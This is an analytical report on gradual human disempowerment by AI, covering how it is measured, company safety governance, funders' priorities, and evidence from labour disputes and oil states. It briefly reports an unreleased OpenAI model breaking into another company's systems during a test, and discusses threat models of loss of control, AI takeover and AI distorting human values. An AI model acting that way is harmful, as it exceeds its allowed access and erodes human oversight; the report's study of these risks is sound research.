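Sharma and colleagues' measure can fall as people delegate more to AI. Their lowest rating for action distortion includes conversations in which the AI helps only with low-stakes or technical tasks. A company could hand all its programming to Claude without anyone counting as situationally disempowered, as long as the managers understood what was happening and wanted it. Software development, the largest category of use, has one of the lowest rates partly for this reason.

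The definition also leaves out most loss of skill. For example, the researchers do not count someone as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. This is reasonable for an individual, but the definition would also exclude what the council in the regional example lost along with its caseworkers.

The data are also limited because the study covers consumers, not businesses that build Claude into their own software, and treats each conversation separately. Even a complete record of what people typed would not show whether an employer had dismissed anyone or whether a minister could still overrule a system.

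Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than what they measured, and write that it could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. They suggest the two may be linked. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if the AI distorts what those teams value, important work could drift away from human values. Their study did not test this economic hypothesis, and they leave structural forms of disempowerment to future research.

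### Who inside a company could act?

A company can take full responsibility for a risk, as Anthropic's arrangements for the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons show. A written policy sets out what the company must do, and tests provide information about the risk. A designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant decisions on development and release and reviews major contracts. This officer and the chief executive decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and roughly once a year an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The company adopted these arrangements voluntarily, and its board can change the policy, which has gone through nine versions since 2023. Still, the arrangements give identifiable people responsibility for the risk and a way to stop a release.

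Research on society has a much weaker position. The policy mentions Anthropic's "societal impacts research" once, as a way of addressing concerns other than catastrophic risk, and gives the researchers no formal part in release decisions. In March 2026 Anthropic combined that team with its economists and the group that tests its models for dangerous abilities to form the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. The institute makes questions about society more prominent. Its remit to study them comes closer to the first test of ownership than anything in the frameworks, but does not oblige anyone to reduce the problems it studies.

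OpenAI's procedure also focuses the company's oversight on the risks it tracks. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are sufficient and can recommend more tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision. A researcher who found that customers were becoming unable to work without the company's products could take this to the same leaders, but the finding would not trigger a review under any of the tracked categories.

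Publishing findings partly makes up for a safety team's lack of power. Sharma and colleagues published results that were awkward for their employer, including the rise over time and the higher ratings, and they shared their prompts so that other companies could repeat the work. This is good evidence that Anthropic allows some unwelcome findings to be published, but it does not establish a right to publish, and outsiders cannot know which studies a company has withheld. Findings can also change the next model informally, if the people who train it read them and agree. The researchers propose preference models that reward empowering answers, which a developer could adopt without any new institution. This would help the person who asks Claude what to say to a partner, but not the region that has lost its caseworkers.

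Accountability is the weakest of the four. If Anthropic ignored its own rules on biological weapons, an employee could point to the breach, but no one at the company would have failed at an assigned task if its products contributed to a general loss of human influence.

### Revenue and restraint

Developers earn more when customers delegate more tasks to their models, and a customer that has dismissed the people who used to do those tasks is less likely to leave. A safety team that tried to limit delegation would therefore be working against its employer's main source of income. Anthropic acknowledges a milder version of this conflict in its policy, writing that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

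AI companies do sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. One of its unreleased models had broken into another company's systems during a test, and Astra seemed close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. In late November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

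These cases suggest that companies don't always put revenue first. But each time, the company could keep selling its existing models and expect to resume once it had better safeguards. An AI that hacks other companies is also bad for business. To limit how much people delegate to AI, a company would have to sell less of a product that works well, to customers who want it, with no obvious point at which to resume. Neither company's record shows that it would do this.

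The reason to involve these companies anyway is their data. No university or statistics office could have analysed 1.5 million private conversations with Claude, and only developers can see in detail which tasks people give to their models. Anthropic already publishes some of this information in its Economic Index. Developers are useful sources for whoever is responsible for the problem, provided that someone else can check the figures and decide what to ask for. But a developer would be a poor sole judge of whether its customers depend on it too much.

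### What the companies and a former insider say

The companies' leaders describe human control in terms that seem to cover gradual disempowerment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that AI should "maximize human empowerment". Earlier that month, Altman argued that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

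OpenAI's proposed remedy is narrower than this language suggests. Altman and Brockman want evolving limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed evolving limits as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be unfair to a first proposal, but even firm limits on capability would leave organisations free to hand more work to existing models.

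Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar emphasis in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and "the societies that govern it". His examples of how developers' choices matter are cyberattacks, biological weapons and losing control of a model, which are the risks a developer can do most about by itself. On his account, the other risks are partly society's responsibility, which leaves gradual disempowerment to governments whose laws do not cover it.

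David Duvenaud, who led a team at Anthropic that tested whether models were aligned, told Wiblin that research on the more familiar danger of losing control of AI systems was still "massively underinvested in", and that work on aligning civilisation as a whole was even more neglected relative to its importance. He thinks the most likely future involves both dangers, with society going some way towards gradual disempowerment before someone fails to align a powerful system. But he also thinks it is far harder to make progress on civilisation than on models. Safety staff can test a model before release and change it if it fails, but they have no comparable way to test a change to a parliament or a tax system.

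## Why have the large funders given it so little?

Philanthropists give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, but none of the largest funders appears to name gradual disempowerment as a priority. Nobody seems to have published a total for spending on it, so "little" is an inference from what funders advertise. The funders don't seem to have explained the omission. The best clues to their reasons are how they compare problems and the views of researchers close to them, several of whom doubt that money spent now would do much good.

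### What the money pays for

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, covers eleven funders. Its estimates add up to about $550 million for 2025 and almost $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and a few grants may appear twice because some funders give to others. The five largest funders account for nearly all the money.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated interests in AI safety |
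|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Technical safety, governance, training people for the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Advice to major donors; funds for frontier AI and digital minds |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between advanced AI systems |
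| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Existential risk, including legal limits on AI |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, so the $1 billion estimate may be too high. But its AI giving has grown fast, with grants for technical AI safety alone rising from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

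The organisation's main invitation to people who study institutions was a call for work on AI governance, which closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* listed six subject areas:

- technical tools for governance, such as tests of models
- government policy
- the policies of frontier AI companies
- international agreements
- law
- strategic analysis and "threat modeling", the study of how AI could cause a catastrophe

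A proposal on gradual disempowerment could have fitted the last of these. But the call gave two examples of how AI could cause catastrophe, deliberate misuse and loss of control over autonomous systems, both of which Kulveit and colleagues left out of their scenario. The call also excluded governance work without "likely major relevance" to global catastrophic risks, so applicants would first have had to persuade the staff that a slow, lawful loss of influence counts as one.

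A second call had the opposite restriction. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* excluded work focused mainly on the catastrophic end of the transition, which Coefficient Giving left to its AI fund. According to Arizona State University's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026), Coefficient Giving expected to spend $10–30 million on helping AI improve health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. One example, reproduced in Technion's notice of the call (2026), was a programme to help emerging economies withstand AI's disruption of their labour markets.

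Gradual disempowerment does not fit neatly into either call. A study of whether governments become less responsive to citizens as wages shrink would start with ordinary economics but also concern a possible catastrophe. Staff on either programme might have accepted such a study, but neither programme requested one in its call.

Some foundations fund work on part of the problem without calling it disempowerment. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, backed by ten philanthropies, offers $10 million for work in the United States on education, labour and the economy, and arts and culture. It calls for AI to "enhance, rather than replace, workers", which is close to the distinction between augmentation and automation. Grants of $75,000 to $1 million could pay for workers to organise around enforceable standards for AI in their workplace, or for teachers to hold an assembly that sets rules for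 schools. The call excludes research-only projects, so it wouldn't fund a study that only measured how much work people had delegated to AI.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, planned a $2–4 million round for "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment" in 2026, according to the grants database Granted AI. Making individuals more capable is a different aim from keeping institutions dependent on them. EA Funds, which pools donations from many people, comes closer with its new Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million. That fund's main focus includes "post-AGI governance", meaning how to run a society once AI can do most of what people do. The UK government's AI Security Institute could also support some of this work through its grants for systemic safety.

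Coefficient Giving may be moving in the same direction. Caleb Watney, its new head of public policy, is building a team to strengthen the institutions that will have to deal with powerful AI. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026), he lists labour transition, state capacity and concentration of power among the problems a political system must handle, and acknowledges that Coefficient Giving has done less on some of these in the past. He wants policies that preserve "societal and individual agency". One of his proposals is to give Congress more capacity to oversee the government's use of AI, which would help with one part of gradual disempowerment.

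### Who works on it

Few groups study the thesis itself. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group led the original paper. According to *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026), the AI Objectives Institute has a programme on the subject and includes another of the paper's co-authors. Collins also lists the Center for AI Safety and Secure AI Future, but mainly because they mention a related worry, "human enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI even for basic tasks.

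In a profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, Fenwick (2025) adds the research organisations Forethought and Rethink Priorities, as well as Coefficient Giving, as possible places to do relevant research. None of these lists includes staff numbers. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on many other risks.

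80,000 Hours labels Fenwick's profile "exploratory". In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it placed gradual disempowerment among "emerging priorities", which it considers more speculative but possibly critical later. Its current list of core problems includes power-seeking AI and extreme power concentration.

These assessments are not fully independent. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and Forethought reports that its research was one of the main influences on the new ranking. The ranking may still be right, but a doubt shared by a few people can affect what a career adviser recommends, what researchers study and which applications a funder receives.

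### How funders compare problems

Coefficient Giving first created the method behind such rankings. The more precise version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the good done by an extra dollar into three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much people already spend, since the best opportunities tend to go first. Put together:

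good done per extra dollar ≈ scale × share solved by doubling ÷ current spending

Take two fields that would be equally bad to leave unsolved. All the figures are invented.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending per year | $150 million | $5 million |
| Share of the problem solved by doubling it | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share solved by an extra $5 million | about 0.17% | 0.5% |

Field A looks ten times more solvable. But $5 million would double field B, and it is only a thirtieth of what it would take to double field A. Each extra dollar therefore does about three times as much good in B. A would be the better use of the money if doubling B would solve less than about 0.17% of the problem.

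A funder that thinks of gradual disempowerment as field B would have to know whether the true figure is nearer 0.5% or 0.1%, and nobody has evidence precise enough to tell. So two people can agree on the method, the scale and the spending, and still disagree about whether to fund the field at all.

The scoring tables also allow solvability to differ between problems by a factor of 10,000, which is disputed. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that in practice the range is usually only a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would make a very neglected problem a good bet more often. *Against neglectedness* objects that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight with too little justification. The argument for a narrower range strengthens the case for funding work on gradual disempowerment only if it is a typical problem, and a problem for which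 nobody has a plausible plan could be an exception.

Current spending is hard to count too. Unions, competition authorities and election observers may help people keep their influence, although few of them do so with AI in mind. 80,000 Hours usually counts only deliberate effort as spending, and lowers the solvability score if indirect effort has already used up the easy opportunities. It also warns that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad one. For example, "measure how many decisions ministries delegate to AI" might score better than "keep humanity in charge of its institutions", even though the first is part of the second.

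### Reasons to put it off

Some researchers find the thesis hard to state precisely. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI misalignment, said in a discussion of research projects on gradual disempowerment that he couldn't keep in mind a version of it that both made sense to him and matched the paper's claims. A reader of the paper's online announcement asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. A vague problem makes it hard for a funder to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

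Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's lead authors, partly accepts the criticism. In his list of research projects (May 2025), he writes that some readers seem to have thought the paper was mainly about competition, and that the authors had not explained the rest perfectly. Technology can also make people act against their own interests when nobody gains a competitive advantage, as some drugs do. He suggests asking which parts of the problem would remain if a single world government could regulate all competition.

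Tom Davidson, who left Coefficient Giving in 2025, questions whether gradual disempowerment is a separate risk. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the most convincing versions depend either on misaligned AI or on power passing to a small group of people. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the US, China and the top AI companies could lose control if truthful AI systems warned them about it. If he is right, money for alignment and for preventing power grabs already covers much of the danger.

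Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". If it means that an AI does roughly what its developer wants, people could still gradually lose power in a society full of aligned systems. If it means that AI carries out what humanity would want after careful reflection, gradual disempowerment is almost impossible by definition. Davidson also grants that wealthy people could end up with nearly all the power by letting markets run, without trying to seize it, and protection against coups would do little about that. Rose Hadshar, in *New 80k problem profile*, lists the relative importance of power grabs and gradual dynamics among the things she wishes researchers understood better.

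Davidson tried to build the strongest version of the thesis and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about twenty frontier developers and hundreds of companies adapting their models for customers. In his scenario, people who let AI pursue worthless goals get ahead of those who don't, and adopt beliefs that justify doing so. They come to prefer AI systems that play down the long-term harm, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. Truthful systems are still available, but fewer and fewer people want to use them.

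A more practical objection is that no intervention is known to work. Fenwick lists the possible lack of good solutions as one reason not to prioritise the problem, and Coefficient Giving's governance call asked every applicant for a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk. Douglas calls one obvious remedy, bureaucratic barriers to replacing people, "basically doomed in the long term, and pretty crucial in the short term".

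Greenblatt's *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025) also proposes requiring AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, so that many firms could compete to offer AI that is loyal to its user. He would give everyone an AI representative to advise and act for them. It could invest a person's savings as skilfully as a bank does, or notice that a company no longer answered to its shareholders. He thinks this would resolve most of the problem if it happened early enough, and that these representatives could later study how to align a whole civilisation.

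This is one form of the argument that people should concentrate on aligning AI because aligned AI will help solve the problem later. Critics replying to Greenblatt argued that a government or large company could run far more AI, and better AI, than a citizen. They also argued that institutions with lawyers and strategists will use AI best while it still needs skilled people to direct it, and that by the time it needs no direction, many citizens may have little left to bargain with.

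One of the original paper's authors replied differently under the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, saying that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each person gains more by breaking it. The author was not certain, and thought the disagreement depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together. Experiments with groups of AI agents could give some early evidence, and Douglas's list includes such simulations.

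Others expect society to respond without special help. Douglas reports the common view that people will have strong incentives to solve the problem anyway, which would leave little for a philanthropist to add. Davidson argues that work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond, whereas an AI takeover or a coup might become obvious only when it was too late to stop. The argument for waiting assumes that elections and markets would correct the problem, which funders can't settle, and that somebody is watching closely enough to see it emerge.

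Finally, many researchers think other risks come first. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of everyone despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. Applying that ratio to the invented example would reverse its result. If the scale of field B were a tenth as large, each dollar would do about three times more good in A, and doubling B would have to solve more than 1.7% of the problem for a dollar to do more good there.

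That guess deserves only modest weight, because some of the most detailed arguments against funding more research on gradual disempowerment are based on very little research. Davidson said he spent a couple of days on the paper and called his notes very rough, and Greenblatt said he spent about an hour and a half on his proposals.

### The case for small early grants

A funder can accept most of these doubts and still pay for measurement. Douglas thinks a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of his projects in 10 to 20 hours. He most wishes he had time to develop a set of indicators of human influence, and he thinks even small parts of it would be worth doing. A national survey repeated every year would cost much more than a student project, but far less than developing a new safety technique or campaigning to change the law.

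Coefficient Giving has paid for this sort of work before. It supported Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022 that publishes data on computing power and trends in AI models. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) explained that companies often have little commercial reason to produce such data. That also applies to data on how much their customers have delegated to AI.

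Early evidence also has option value, meaning it allows a better choice later. The 0.5% for field B could be an average of two possibilities, a four-in-five chance that doubling the effort would solve only 0.05% of the problem and a one-in-five chance that it would solve 2.3%. The money should go to A in the first case, but B is almost fourteen times better in the second. A study that revealed which case was true could be worth far more than its direct contribution to solving the problem, and it would be useful even to a funder who expected the first case. 80,000 Hours makes the general point that a problem nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think.

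Waiting would make it hard to know how fast the number of delegated decisions had changed. If a government starts counting them in 2032, it cannot go back and count those made in 2026.

Coefficient Giving's history supports small bets on unclear problems. When it began funding AI safety in 2015, the work seemed highly speculative, and the field lacked skilled people and a clear strategy. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme that students started as a side project. The first class had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 at a time, and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. The chief executive's letter describes successes, so it is weak evidence of how often such bets fail. But Coefficient Giving would not have made this grant if it had required a proven intervention.

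A lack of good applications could explain some of the gap. The head of Coefficient Giving's AI governance team wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. Watney also expects the limit to be people rather than money. On this view, gradual disempowerment gets little funding because hardly anyone has applied for money to work on it.

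But people decide what to propose partly by what they expect someone to fund. In the governance call, staff wrote that they expected to be less excited about subjects outside the six listed, and that they preferred to start with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year, far more than a small pilot study needs. EA Funds argues that the number of people who try to start organisations isn't fixed, and that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) describes strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. A subject that the largest funder doesn't mention may be dropped at such a meeting, before anyone writes an application.

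Money alone would not fix this. Coefficient Giving says openly that it wants projects on information security and on ways to verify international AI treaties, but it still doesn't get enough good ones. Douglas's experience suggests that some people are interested in working on gradual disempowerment even without pay. He offered comments to the first ten people who sent him a one-page plan, and according to a later note on his post, he had received seven.

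Coefficient Giving could test whether the shortage is real through what it calls active grantmaking, in which its staff define a missing project, look for someone to lead it and persuade that person to take the money. Its chief executive also wants more staff to act as "general managers" who take full responsibility for a problem, as one colleague does for farm animal welfare and another for pandemics. A manager for gradual disempowerment could commission the first few years of data without waiting for applications. But a private funder can change its mind at any time. When Coefficient Giving closed its governance call, it moved staff to gaps it considered critical, and it had not decided when to open another call.

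## Do elections and markets already do the job?

Shops stock clothes people want without a ministry overseeing them, because shops that don't lose customers. Similar pressures might preserve human influence over institutions. Voters can remove a government, workers can strike, courts can enforce rights, customers can go elsewhere, and investors can sell their shares in a company whose automation goes badly. They all know their own situation better than a central agency could, and they can act without an agreed measure of human influence. If they notice losses of influence early and respond strongly, no institution needs to be responsible for preventing gradual disempowerment.

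Earlier automation gives this view some support. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the US labour share has stayed near 60% for more than a century. Machines took over one narrow task after another, and people moved into work machines couldn't do.

### What people have won since 2023

Hollywood's writers won the best-known limits on AI at work after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under the Writers Guild of America's three-year contract, studios cannot treat AI as a writer or make writers use it, and must tell writers when material they are given came from AI. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. Actors struck for 118 days that year, and studios must now get their consent and pay them to use digital copies of them. In 2024 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts stopped work for three days, and their next contract kept a ban on fully automated port equipment.

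Legislators have reserved some roles for people. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000, though therapists may still use AI for paperwork. Since January 2025, health insurers in California can refuse a treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or another qualified clinician makes that decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed three other bills passed by California's legislature. Two, passed in 2023 and 2024, would have required a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, and the third, passed in 2025, would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI when they discipline or dismiss workers.

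AI has also begun to matter in elections. In November 2025, voters in Georgia removed two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills with data centres' power demand as a major theme. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but that December President Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court.

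Courts have mostly protected existing rights. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, but the judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was fair use.

Customers have had mixed reactions to companies replacing human work with AI. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company began hiring people again so that customers could always reach one. Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, drew an angry reaction in 2025 when it said it would gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do, yet that summer it had 40% more daily users than a year earlier. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, now certifies books as "Human Authored".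 The label helps readers who want human work find it, but doesn't show how many would pay more for it.

People can therefore still change how organisations use AI. But nearly all of these cases began with a harm that somebody could see, such as a lost job, a bad answer from a chatbot or a higher electricity bill. The strikes also succeeded because studios needed people to write scripts and ports needed people to unload ships, and a strike has little force once the employer can do without the strikers.

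### Do people have to be needed?

Kulveit and colleagues begin their reply to the optimists by noting that governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this need made states more responsive. A country that depends on a motivated army, for example, has a reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd.

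Pensioners suggest that political rights can outlast a person's economic value. Most of them neither work nor serve in the military, yet they keep their votes and many governments treat them well. Their position may still depend on the usefulness of today's workers, who have parents and expect to retire themselves.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who otherwise agrees with the thesis, also doubts that taxes matter much. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, he alludes to Mitt Romney's 2012 complaint about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. He thinks ordinary people have some protection because they can stop working or rebel, and the people in power know it.

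According to this argument, these checks weaken as the need for people falls. People keep the right to vote when they lose their jobs, but a government might face weaker consequences for ignoring that right or taking it away. If AI ran most offices and factories, a general strike would stop very little. If AI did most police work, there would be fewer officers who could refuse an order.

Bargaining power could start to fall before AI can do the work, because people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. Pay could also mislead voters. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Voters who judged the situation by their pay would think it was going well in the years when it was easiest to act.

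Losses of human influence in one area would matter less if other institutions made up for them. Governments can regulate companies that become too powerful, and newspapers and campaigners can push governments to do so. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions' influence on each other can also spread harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence public attitudes and the law. AI companies similarly have a reason to oppose rules that would reduce their future profits, and success would give them more money to spend on the next campaign.

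These connections don't automatically work for or against people. Institutions that are still fairly responsive could correct a failing one, as many governments eventually did with the tobacco industry. A downward spiral therefore requires something that weakens the economy, culture and the state at about the same time. Kulveit and colleagues point to incentives that affect all three: companies want lower costs, states want an advantage over their rivals, and some people want an AI companion without the stigma. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how strong these incentives are compared with the forces opposing them.

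### What oil states show

The main real-world evidence for the thesis comes from rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. If governments that don't need their people's taxes are less democratic, governments funded by AI profits might be too.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used statistical models of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to separate the effect of oil on democracy from other influences, such as religion. Countries that exported a lot of oil were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. Exporters of other minerals showed a similar pattern, but exporters of other commodities did not.

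Ross considered three explanations. A government with oil money can tax people lightly and spend freely on its supporters, so fewer people demand a say. It can also pay for stronger internal security forces. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social changes that usually favour democracy. The part about taxes is closest to the argument about AI, but not everyone accepts it. Ross quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but not pressure for democracy.

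Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea that oil holds back democracy in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil states might be undemocratic for older reasons unrelated to oil, so they used data from 1800 to 2006 to check whether each country became less democratic as its own resource income grew. They plotted 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. More resource wealth went with less democracy in eight, with more democracy in 19, and with no clear pattern in the other 26. Their statistical models, which covered up to 163 countries, also gave no evidence that oil held democracy back.

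Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran those models on the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross found no strong evidence that oil hindered democracy before this change, but a clear negative effect afterwards. A simple comparison of how often countries became democratic shows the same pattern.

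| Annual oil income per person (2007 dollars) | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, 1940–1980 | Yearly chance, 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Above $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Below $500 | 1.66% | 3.51% |
| Above $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

These differences add up. A dictatorship with a 3.70% chance of becoming democratic each year has about a 56% chance of doing so within 22 years. At 1.56% a year, the chance is about 29%.

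Andersen and Ross also point out that Haber and Menaldo's country-by-country graphs compare oil states with their own past and lack a control group. Many oil states became more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil democratized further and faster, so the oil states' gains are weak evidence against a curse.

The later study is more convincing because it explains why the earlier ones disagreed, but Andersen and Ross write that they cannot prove that government control of oil profits caused the change. The estimated effect is also modest in some versions of their model. A large rise in oil income (about $2,600 per person) lowers a country's score on a 100-point scale of democracy over five years by one point with the break in 1980 and by 4.7 points with the break in 1984. There are also regional exceptions. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, citing the political scientist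 Thad Dunning, oil-rich countries in Latin America have been more democratic on average than others in the region.

The evidence is least worrying for countries that are already democracies. Andersen and Ross note that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on democracies. By Ross's figures, Norway's fuel exports were worth 13% of its economic output in 1995, and it remained a democracy. These studies give little reason to expect AI profits alone to turn a democracy into a dictatorship. They better support the narrower concern that AI revenue could make an existing dictatorship harder to replace.

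It also matters who gets the money. Oil seems to have begun helping dictators stay in power only once governments controlled the profits. If AI companies kept most of their profits, the comparison with oil states would be weaker, and the companies might be a greater worry than governments.

The comparison with oil, though, understates how little a government might need people. Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and even the richest oil monarchy needs people as officials and police. AI could reduce the need for people in all these roles at once. Oil-rich democracies suggest that a government can stay democratic when much of its money comes from somewhere other than wages, but no country has yet had a government that hardly needs people at all.

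### Could people keep up by owning capital?

People who lose their wages might keep their influence if they own the companies that AI makes rich. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson expects people to keep owning capital by default and to have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. Even if they do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and a government could tax anything above that at more than 50%. Davidson also sees no reason why competition would lead AI systems to own property, since a person could let an AI make money unsupervised and still keep the proceeds.

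He makes a similar argument about culture. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still decide what sells. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people own enough capital for this to work, so wealth would become very concentrated. He therefore answers the claim that everyone will lose influence, but not the claim that most people will.

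Even owners of capital may find it hard to keep up. David Duvenaud pointed out to Wiblin that the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created. Good AI advisers might have told them to buy factories. But owners also depend on the state to enforce their property rights. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, someone who lives entirely on dividends has no wage to fall back on if the government takes her shares.

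The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects AI to be widely owned and doubts that AI systems would collude against people. He considers "checks and balances forever" the more likely outcome. Mowshowitz replies that people could lose control without collusion. He argues that owners who approve each decision will lose to those who let AI act alone, so everyone could own a powerful AI and still control very little. He adds that competition between AI systems would not protect people, just as checks and balances between humans do not keep monkeys alive.

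Mowshowitz regards gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers align AI with its users, and thinks humanity would be unlikely to survive it for long. Davidson thinks other dangers from AI are much more likely. They disagree largely because they have different ideas of control. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to a more competent and well-aligned AI could increase people's control over what happens to them, while Mowshowitz thinks that an owner who can no longer follow the decisions has already lost control. Nobody has observed a society in which AI makes most decisions, so both estimates are largely guesses.

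If the economy grows fast enough, people could still have plenty with a smaller share of it. Suppose people's share of all income falls from 60% to 6% while the economy grows twentyfold. Their total income doubles, and they can buy more of anything factories can produce cheaply. But the supply of land is fixed. If its price rises in line with total spending, people can buy only a tenth as much land as before.

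Political influence is like land in that economic growth adds little to the supply. When people compete for a minister's attention or for advertising time before an election, the outcome depends on how much each can spend compared with everyone else. Growth could make relative disempowerment comfortable and, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, hide it, but growth would not prevent it.

### Would people accept it quietly?

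Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and that people appear in their scenario as onlookers. He wants such accounts to specify how people interpret a new technology, organise for or against it and change its course.

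His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. People may also resist simply because they feel they are losing their freedom to choose. They can act on what they expect AI to do, so a strong reaction could come before the technology they fear. Countries would also respond differently. The EU, with its tradition of workers' rights and social security, might absorb job losses better than the United States.

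History supports his point about conflict. Duvenaud told Wiblin that kings with absolute power ended up as figureheads, but in England this involved a civil war and the execution of Charles I. A slow, peaceful loss of power is one of several possible futures, and Kulveit and colleagues don't show that it is the most likely.

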